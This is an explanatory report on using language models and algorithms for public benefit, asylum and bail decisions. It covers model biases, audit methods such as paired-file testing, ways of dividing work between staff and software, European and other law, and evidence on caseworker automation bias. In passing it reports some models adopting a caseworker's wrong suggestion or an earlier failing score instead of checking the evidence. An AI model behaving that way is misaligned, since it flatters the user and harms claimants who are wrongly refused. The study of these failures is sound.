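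The suggestion cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 15.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did not fall. After the suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found the opposing evidence much less often. Haiku 4.5's searches found it as often as before, but the model still gave more wrong answers. If a caseworker writes "I think she could manage part-time work, please check", one model might therefore check the claim while another just repeats it.

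Models also adopted a wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first in the search results instead of second, by 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, nine of the ten models showed no detectable effect of order. This is a reason to give a model the whole file instead of letting it search, though the full-text test used only five documents of under 20 words each, far less text than 240 pages.

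An earlier decision in the file can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a randomly drawn failing score, presented as the result of an earlier round. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on a company's classification data, a wrong label in the prompt reversed about 10% of otherwise correct judgments. A model asked to reconsider a benefit case will often have an earlier refusal in its input.

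A prejudiced way of thinking in the prompt seems to do less damage than a wrong conclusion. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put a message from a user before each decision. The message was either neutral or showed one of nine biases, such as anchoring. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, Gemma 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and measured the strength of each model's bias from 0 to 1. The design separates two effects:

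total effect = effect of any message + effect of its biased content

In the smaller Llama model, a neutral message raised bias from 0.350 to 0.436, while a biased message raised it only to 0.401. The total effect of the biased message was therefore 0.051, made up of 0.086 from receiving a message at all and −0.035 from its biased content. The total effect was positive in six of the eight models, but the biased content clearly increased bias in only one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the total effect was negative. Users did not pass on their particular bias either, since a message that showed anchoring was no more likely than any other to make the model anchor. All eight models are old by late 2026, so the finding that a neutral message can raise bias needs to be retested on newer ones.

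### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some studies found that this reduces anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller opened with a high price. Buyers that ran on the reasoning models o1 and QwQ conceded less than buyers without extended reasoning.

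Kraishan found no such benefit on judgment questions. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than their closest non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference could be due to chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. The two results may be compatible, because Takenami and colleagues set o1 to its highest reasoning effort, whereas GPT-5.1 in Kraishan's test produced only about 117 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question. A negotiator also has a reason to distrust the other side's number, which a model reading a case file may lack. An agency shouldn't pay for longer reasoning to reduce bias unless its own tests show that it helps.

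### Errors that people do not make

Some of a model's errors have no close human counterpart. For example, Cheung and colleagues did not find the tendency to answer "no" in people. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgments can change when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

People show order effects too, but these can be extreme in models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between two items, then swapped the order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 and 66% for Qwen 2.5. A model's answers to the same question can also vary far more than an agency could accept. In Liu's employment case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million on the same facts.

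The two kinds of error call for different checks. A caseworker who reviews the model's advice may miss an inherited human bias because they are likely to share it. They would know that the label "(A)" is no reason to refuse a claim, but they can't tell from a single answer whether the label affected it. The only way to find out is to change the label and ask the model again.

### One error across a whole caseload

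Suppose five of an agency's 50 caseworkers wrongly believe that a planned operation never excuses a late form. If 10,000 claimants file late because of planned operations and the work is evenly spread, these five will wrongly refuse about 1,000 of them. A language model that consistently makes the same mistake will wrongly refuse all 10,000. Applying again won't help, as with the model trained on irregular address histories. Other agencies that use the model may have the same problem.

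Errors that look random can become systematic when case files follow a fixed order. If a model gives more weight to whichever report comes first, the effect might average out across files in random order. But if an office template always puts the agency examiner's report before the one from the claimant's own doctor, the error works against every claimant whose doctor disagrees with the examiner.

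### The paired-file test

An agency can look for such errors without knowing the right decision in each case. It takes 500 closed files and makes a copy of each that differs in one detail the law treats as irrelevant. In Lind's file, the copy might add that she was once refused a library grant. Other pairs could differ in the claimant's name, the order of the medical reports or an opening remark by the caseworker. Legal staff should confirm beforehand that the detail is irrelevant. The model reads each version in a fresh session so the first answer can't influence the second.

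| | Copy approved | Copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original approved | 320 | 40 |
| Original refused | 15 | 125 |

In this invented result, the extra detail flips 40 files to refusal and 15 to approval. Approvals fall from 360 to 335, a net shift of 25 in 500, or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. If the detail made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, so the test uses only the pairs that flipped:

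(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 11.4 less than once in a thousand tests. The net shift is plausibly between about 2 and 8 percentage points. If 10,000 files a year contain such a detail, a shift of 5 percentage points means 500 more refusals a year.

The agency should also run the unchanged files a second time. Suppose 24 answers flip on the rerun, 13 to refusal and 11 to approval. Instability would then explain perhaps 24 of the 55 flips in the main test, but hardly any of the net shift. The rerun matters even more if the added detail flips 40 files each way, because McNemar's statistic would then be zero. The 80 flips, compared with 24 on the rerun, would still show that the detail affects decisions, in different directions in different files.

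Some systems always give the same answer to an identical prompt, so rerunning it is uninformative. The agency can instead add a harmless sentence of similar length and count how many answers change, much as Weerasekara and colleagues used a neutral message. If it tests 20 details at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm. Dividing that level by 20 raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to about 9.1, which the example still exceeds.

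If the model only summarises, the agency can check whether a decisive fact, such as the nerve damage on page 171, appears in both summaries. To check for the "no" bias, the agency can keep the file the same and reverse the question.

A model can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If it refuses both versions of every file, its decision never changes within a pair. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note the same limit in the consistency checks they used in *Can LLMs Rank?*. They had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models rank homeless households and emergency patients by comparing two at a time. They counted how often a model contradicted itself by putting A above B, B above C and C above A, and measured how much its ranking changed between runs. Llama did best on the first check and Qwen on the second, but neither check can detect a perfectly consistent bias. To detect that, the agency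 needs files with settled answers, such as those from a noise audit.

### Fixes and what they cost

The easiest fix is a standard question template, which can stop caseworkers from typing their own view before the model answers. This should help most with models like GPT-5.6 Luna. The template should state both outcomes ("accept or reject") instead of asking for a yes or no.

Telling the model to avoid bias is less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that such instructions greatly reduced the preference for the first option in opinion questions, but made judgments about matters such as anchoring 4.4% less accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift in scores. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions, but only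 by about a tenth. With so few questions, this could be chance.

Hiding an irrelevant fact is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because a number that isn't in the prompt can't anchor the answer. Software could remove the library grant, the claimant's name and the previous caseworker's estimate before the model reads the file. But somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. If an earlier refusal contains medical findings that show whether Lind's spine has got worse, the agency could keep the findings and remove the outcome. Software can also delete too much when it removes details from 240 pages of free text.

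Reversing the order of the documents is easy to automate. The agency runs the model twice, once with the examiner's report first and once with the doctor's letter first, and sends the file to a caseworker if the answers differ. This doubles the cost of running the model. If the model is as sensitive to order as the three that Huang and colleagues tested, a third or more of the files could go to staff. The check also misses errors that the model makes in both orders.

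Several models can correct each other only where their biases differ. Given the results of the cross-tuning experiment, two products built on the same pretrained model probably share biases, even if different companies tuned them, so agencies should ask suppliers which model each product is built on. Models with different origins can also err in the same way, as all seven of Kraishan's models anchored in the same direction. Averaging several estimates from one model is no substitute for using models with different biases. In one of Jhang's tests, averaging increased the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b by about 10 percentage points and reduced that of Sonnet 5.5 by about 4.

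Fixed criteria replace a broad question with narrow ones. The agency can ask whether Lind was in hospital on the deadline, which dates she was there, and which page of the file records it, instead of asking whether she had a good reason for filing late. A caseworker can check each answer in seconds, and a leaning towards "no" has less scope to affect it. There is little direct evidence for this. The models in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues had written scoring criteria and still followed the earlier score, although the effect was much smaller for computer code (0.05 points) than for summaries (0.32). Narrow questions also leave out whatever the people who wrote them did not foresee.

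Researchers can also alter a model's internal processing. Huang and colleagues located patterns of activity associated with bias and suppressed them while the model ran, which cut biased answers by 26% to 32%. This took away almost none of Llama's general ability but lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an agency could use it only on an open model or with the supplier's help.

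Removing a bias does not automatically improve decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often work well, and that somebody has to choose which ones a model should keep. Xiao and Yu report that some instructions made models open opposing evidence more often, but the models' answers became less accurate. After each change, an agency should therefore repeat the paired-file test on new files and check accuracy on files with settled answers.

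## Dividing the decision between staff and machine

Once an agency knows where its staff and its software make mistakes, it can divide the work between them. It can automate rule-bound cases completely, let software decide clear cases and refer doubtful ones to staff, split each case into subtasks for staff and software, or show caseworkers the software's advice on every case. A claim like Rosa Lind's may need more than one of these arrangements, because checking her contribution record and judging her reason for filing late are very different tasks.

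### Automating rule-bound cases

Full automation suits decisions where the agency already has reliable facts and the rule gives only one answer. Each decision then costs almost nothing, but someone has to write the rule, update it when the law changes and list the cases it doesn't fit. If the rule is wrong, the software applies the mistake to everyone the rule covers.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and expanded nationally in 2016. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only yearly totals, so the software divided each total by 26. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job, claimed benefit for the other half and truthfully reported no income. His yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of his 13 fortnights on benefit.

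Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the person. The agency wrote to people and asked them to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or had no payslips, the software could use their average income and raise a debt.

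In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The program did its arithmetic correctly, so it would have passed a test of whether it worked as designed. An agency has to test the rule itself, on people with irregular as well as steady incomes, and have a lawyer confirm that the rule matches the statute.

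### Automating grants and reserving refusals for people

One compromise is to let software approve claims but never refuse them, as Canada's immigration department does when it sorts visitor visa applications. Entitled people with simple claims get their money sooner, and nobody loses a benefit unless a person decides it.

When software approves some claims and refers the rest to staff, it can change the mix of claims that staff see. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claimants are entitled, and the software approves 600 claims, 590 of them correctly. Staff receive the other 400, of which 210 are valid. The share of valid claims they see falls from four in five to about one in two. If they come to treat a referral as a sign that something is wrong, they may refuse more of the 210 valid claims, which are likely to come from people with unusual records.

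Wrong approvals are also hard to detect, because people rarely appeal when they get what they asked for. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the UK chief inspector, describes an internal check of 47 cases in which caseworkers had granted asylum. In 37 of them, the file did not contain enough evidence to support a decision. The check was small, and people had made these decisions, but errors in automated approvals could be just as hard to detect.

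An agency can address both problems by sending caseworkers a random sample of the claims the software would have approved, without marking them as such. The sample shows how often the software approves claims wrongly, and it keeps ordinary claims in their queue.

Some decisions can do harm either way. Closing a child protection case suits the parents but may leave the child in danger. Even wrongly approving Lind's claim could hurt her if the agency discovers the mistake three years later and demands the money back.

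### Deferring uncertain cases

Deferral suits a large flow of similar cases in which the software is usually right and its confidence scores separate the safe cases from the doubtful ones. If those scores are accurate, an agency should send a case to a caseworker when

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review + caseworker's error rate × cost of an error

Suppose a wrong decision does £1,000 of harm, a caseworker's review costs £40, and caseworkers get 5% of such cases wrong. The average cost of sending a case to a caseworker is then £90 (£40 for the review and £50 for the harm from errors), so the agency should defer every case in which the software's confidence is below 91%. If caseworkers get 15% wrong, the average cost rises to £190 and the threshold falls to 81%. How many cases the agency should defer therefore depends on its caseworkers' accuracy as well as the software's.

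Deferral is more complicated when people compete for the same places, such as hospital appointments or training courses, because each assignment limits the others. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, developed a system called CoMatch for this problem. It works as follows for 20 patients and ten appointment times with two places each:

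1. A model estimates how likely each patient is to attend at each time.
2. The system sets a number *b* of patients to leave to a person. It makes the other 20 − *b* assignments itself, choosing those with the highest total estimated attendance that fit into the available places.
3. A person assigns the remaining *b* patients to the remaining places.
4. The system records the result for all 20 patients and picks a value of *b* for the next group.

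In the last step, it picks the *b* with the highest value of

average result with *b* so far + √(2 ln *T* / number of times it has tried *b*)

where *T* is the planned number of groups. The second term is large for values that the system has rarely tried, so it explores them before settling on the one with the best average. Setting *b* to 0 leaves every patient to the software, and setting it to 20 leaves every patient to the person. The best *b* therefore can't do worse on average than either alone.

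The researchers had 800 people assign patients in an imaginary hospital, with *b* between 5 and 20 and two minutes for each group. To imitate caseworkers with private information, they showed participants accurate chances of attendance but gave the software inaccurate ones. They then used the recorded answers to simulate the search for the best *b*. It was 18, which left the software only two patients to assign, perhaps because 20 were slightly too many for a person to assign in two minutes.

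The best value also differed between people. For the most successful 40% of participants it was 20, so the software didn't help them. For the middle 20% it was 15. The experiment shows that a system can learn how much to defer. But it deliberately gave participants better information than the software, and an agency can't assume that its own staff have this advantage.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that deferral can go wrong when confidence scores are inaccurate. Scores can be accurate on average but badly wrong on unusual cases. Suppose software reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 claims and gets 950 right, but gets only 20 right among the 40 from people who once worked abroad. If caseworkers decide only the claims with confidence below 91%, the software would decide all 40 of these without them.

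The agency therefore shouldn't rely on the machine's confidence alone. It can list features that always send a file to staff, such as foreign work records or conflicting documents, and have staff review a random sample of the decisions the machine made with high confidence. Both measures take staff time, and the list makes people with unusual lives wait longer. Caseworkers who receive only hard cases may also forget what an ordinary one looks like.

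### Narrowing the options

Software can also share a single decision with a caseworker by removing the worst options. In Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each turn they chose one burning square to put out. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the system let the player choose only among squares with

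score ≥ best score − *ε*

apart from a small random adjustment. When *ε* is close to 0, the player usually has to accept the agent's choice, and when it is 1 the player can choose any burning square.

With *ε* at its best setting, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the agent alone. Players achieved this synergy without having to judge when to trust the machine, because they couldn't make the moves that the agent rated as bad. However, Straitouri and colleagues tested a single toy game, with no legal rights at stake.

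Software that hides some options from staff might suit a choice among many workable ones, such as which of 60 training courses to offer a jobseeker. It is much riskier where the law gives officials discretion. Suppose the law lets an agency write off a debt, suspend it or collect it in instalments, and the software hides the first option because staff rarely used it. A caseworker who knows that the debtor is dying then can't write off the debt, even though that is the right decision, and the agency may have unlawfully restricted the official's discretion. A button that restores the hidden options would fix this, but it would also let staff overrule good advice again.

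### Splitting a decision into subtasks

The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This suits long files that mix routine questions with hard ones. The table shows one way to divide Lind's claim.

| Subtask | Question in Lind's claim | Possible division |
|---|---|---|
| Find facts | Was she in hospital on the deadline? | Software finds the page, and the caseworker opens it |
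| Summarise | What do the 240 pages contain about her spine? | A language model drafts with page numbers, and the caseworker checks the decisive passages |
| Predict | Will she be back at work within a year? | A model estimates, if the agency has outcomes to test it against |
| Weigh | Does her doctor's letter outweigh the examiner's report? | The caseworker |
| Decide | Did she have a good reason for filing late? How much is she owed? | The caseworker answers the first question, and fixed-rule software the second |
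| Explain | Why did the agency decide as it did? | The caseworker gives the reasons, and a language model may improve the wording |

The agency has to specify and check every handover, and errors carry forward. If each of six steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all six are right in only about 74% of cases (0.95⁶). At the last step, a language model asked to justify a refusal can also write plausible reasons that the caseworker never had.

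Software may also be least useful on the subtasks where staff most want help. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1 to find case notes about the goals that families had agreed with their caseworkers. The tools could flag progress or departures from the plan, but they missed developments that took social work training to recognise. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

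### How a summary can shape an asylum decision

The UK Home Office's experience shows how much summarising can affect a decision, even though it looks like one of the safest subtasks to automate. In the pilot, its asylum summary tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, cutting the time they spent reviewing a transcript from 72 minutes to about 49.

Users were cautious even though specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it had the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source in a transcript that could run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office relied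 on times that caseworkers logged themselves, in offices it had chosen because they were available.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that, after the national rollout, Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them, compared with 9% in the pilot. Of the 56 summaries they took to a second review, 30 failed again, or 15% of the original sample. If the sample was typical of the estimated 70,000 cases in those months, about 10,000 summaries would have failed both reviews. The specialists may not have used the same standard as in the pilot, so the figures don't prove that the tool got worse. The tool runs on GPT-4o, also a 2024 model, and a newer one might make fewer errors.

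*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a freedom of information reply in which the Home Office explains how it marks the summaries. A summary fails if it is no use for getting to know the case or scores poorly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that point can't fail it. This gap matters more than the exact failure rate, because a caseworker may notice a false statement that conflicts with other evidence but can't tell from the summary that a fact is missing. The applicant is best placed to notice the omission, but according to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI to summarise their cases.

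Ministers' main answer, repeated in an April 2026 reply reprinted by Parallel Parliament, is that the tool only assists caseworkers, who must still read all the evidence. Illingworth replies that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes too far, because caseworkers told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory, and people read faster when they know what a document is about. But nobody has measured how much of the transcript caseworkers still read. Electronic Immigration Network reports a stronger argument from barristers instructed by Open Rights Group, that both Home Office tools filter what caseworkers consider because they write new text instead of merely indexing the sources.

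Caseworkers also make many poor decisions without AI. Tuckett calculated that 54% of asylum decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%, although the department's own figure was 62%. The pilot found similar quality with and without the tool, but both groups probably made many poor decisions. Inspectors also found interviews in which caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers, and a summary of such an interview cannot include what the applicant did not get to say.

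A safer version of the tool would link each statement to a line in the transcript and let the applicant correct the summary before anyone decides. The agency would also have to give caseworkers enough time to read the passages a refusal depends on. This would use some of the 23 minutes, perhaps most of them in complicated cases.

### Advice on every case

Showing staff a recommendation or score for every case suits decisions where caseworkers often have information the machine lacks, or where the law requires an official to decide. This approach saves the least money, because the agency pays for both the machine and a full human review. It fails when staff accept the machine's errors or reject its good advice.

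Agencies can also use scores for every case to ration help when there isn't enough for everyone. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that serving people strictly in order of rank can widen relative gaps between groups as resources shrink. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people who need a home visit. With enough staff for 100 visits, 70 go to people from A and 30 to people from B, but with only enough for 20, 19 go to A and one to B.

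| Visits available | Share of A visited | Share of B visited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 19% | 1% | 19 |

Between the last two rows, the gap falls from 40 to 18 percentage points, while the ratio rises from 2.3 to 19. The ranking may be correct, if members of group A really are in greater need. But an agency that tested the ranking with 100 visits available and then cut its budget would get a very different result from the same scores. The agency could reserve a share of visits for each category of need, but it would then pass over some people with higher scores.

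### European rules on automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits which of these arrangements an agency can choose. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exception for public bodies applies when a law authorises the automated decision and protects the people concerned. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which a disability claim always contains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so agencies should check the text in force.

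An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an official click "approve" on everything. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, neither company would have had to give her the protection of Article 22, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

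That case involved two companies, but a similar argument could apply to a benefit agency whose caseworkers almost always follow a fraud score. An agency that describes its system as advisory should therefore know how often its staff depart from it. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff draw strongly on the score, because they may have reached the same answer independently, but the agency would need evidence that they did.

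The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used to assess eligibility for public benefits or to examine asylum applications. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that they are subject to it.

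These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties on human oversight. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they already had. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the amendment achieved only a delay.

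Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a developer's obligations if it repurposes a third party's system for a high-risk use. An agency that set up a general chatbot to assess disability claims could therefore have more duties than it expects.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a copy of Robodebt, though the GDPR would. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, as long as they don't materially influence the decision or profile people. An EU agency with a tool like the Home Office's might claim this exemption, but its success would depend on how much the summaries influence decisions.

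### Germany and Canada

Under section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Social benefits have a separate provision, which amounts to a legal duty to refer unusual cases to staff. It allows full automation unless something in the case calls for an official, and it requires the authority to take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

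Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, bases the required human role on a system's impact. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, where effects are limited and usually reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The department must also publish the assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and offer them a way to challenge the result.

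The two approaches can lead to opposite results. Waiving a C$20 late fee because someone was ill takes discretion but has low stakes, so Canada's directive might allow software to do it, while Germany's rule would not. Stopping a pension because an official register lists the recipient as dead takes no discretion, but it can ruin someone if the register is wrong. An agency free to set its own policy would do well to apply both tests and keep a person involved in any decision that fails either one.

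### Whether rules on human oversight work

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Green argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. A minister can defend a doubtful tool by pointing out that an official makes every decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame moves from the people who chose the tool to the caseworker who followed it.

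Green proposes to move the burden from the caseworker to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Robodebt supports this proposal. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. An agency that had to publish its legal and practical justification would have found it hard to hide such advice. But the proposal has drawbacks. Experiments and public review take months, during which an agency may keep relying on human decisions that are worse than the software's. Reviewers may also lack the expertise to question a supplier's figures, and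 approval of a system's first version is little evidence that later versions are sound.

Approval in advance can't replace individual review, because it is based on average performance. A system that passes every test may still be wrong about Lind, and only someone who looks at her file and hears her can find that out. Green's criticism also applies most strongly to officials who monitor a machine's output all day. It applies less to an appeal hearing, where the official has a claimant who disputes the result, new evidence and time to consider it.

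Individual review can also expose a fault in the whole system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, the tribunal did not publish them, and nobody with power over the system had to respond to them. The scheme continued for more than two years. An agency can address this by sending every successful appeal that involves software to the body that approved the system and giving that body the power to suspend it.

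## How caseworkers follow and override machine advice

Laws on human oversight rely on caseworkers to follow a machine's good advice and reject its bad advice. But caseworkers can show automation bias, following advice despite signs that it is wrong, or selective adherence, following advice mainly when it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes. A warning to be sceptical of the machine may reduce automation bias, but it also gives staff an excuse to reject advice they dislike, so an agency needs to know which problem it has.

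### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both problems with an invented personnel decision. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Real boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens could realistically play the role. Participants saw a personnel officer's short written review of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, half read that consultants had, and all read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst review, so participants had to choose between the two kinds of evidence.

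The researchers ran three experiments, two with citizens in early 2020 and one with civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies in February 2021. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed that teacher. The rows on surnames include only participants of Dutch descent.

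| Share who followed the score | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Dutch surname | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher is called El Amrani | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often. In every group, most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written review. The teachers were invented, so there is no later performance to show whether these decisions were right. A real board with a score that was 95% accurate would give up a lot of accuracy by ignoring it nine times out of ten.

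The experiments also made automation bias easy to avoid. The contradicting review appeared next to the score, and each participant made only one decision. Rosa Lind's caseworker might have to find the contradicting evidence on page 171, after months in which the score had usually seemed right. Earlier studies found automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that deference could also grow in public agencies as officials gain experience with systems that work well.

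The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than it appears from the citizens' figures. The difference between 8.6% and 12.3% is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who followed the score rose from 6.2% for a Dutch surname to 12.9% for El Amrani. Among participants given the algorithm's score, it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Chance could explain why one increase was larger than the other, but the experiment gives little reason to think that people follow algorithms in particular selectively.

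The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher called El Amrani. They answered weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. The 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm's score almost as often as the consultants' score (6.9% and 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance).

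Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A government-owned organisation ran the survey, so some may instead have given the answer they thought was expected. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, nobody can separate these explanations or tell how long any greater alertness lasted.

### Advice that confirms what staff already think

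Police officers also followed advice selectively, but based on their own professional judgment rather than a stereotype. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

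If caseworkers only ever accepted advice they already agreed with, the advice would be useless because it would never change a decision. In the earlier example, caseworkers who get 800 of 1,000 cases right alone would still get 800 right with advice from a machine that gets 880 right. Selten and colleagues point out that officers who behave this way can stop a faulty recommendation, but the same habit would stop a fair system from correcting a prejudiced officer.

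Court records suggest that selective adherence also occurs in real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Megan Stevenson's study of a 2011 Kentucky reform that required judges to consider risk scores before trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The reform at first led judges to release more people, but this effect almost disappeared within a few years.

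### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether overrides improve decisions, which counting them doesn't show. It studied the courts of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, then recommends release or detention. Judges see the recommendation and often override it. The New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues instead compared judges with a model they had never seen.

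A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because more defendants are free, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those 80 commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have committed misconduct, the judge's overrides added two cases.

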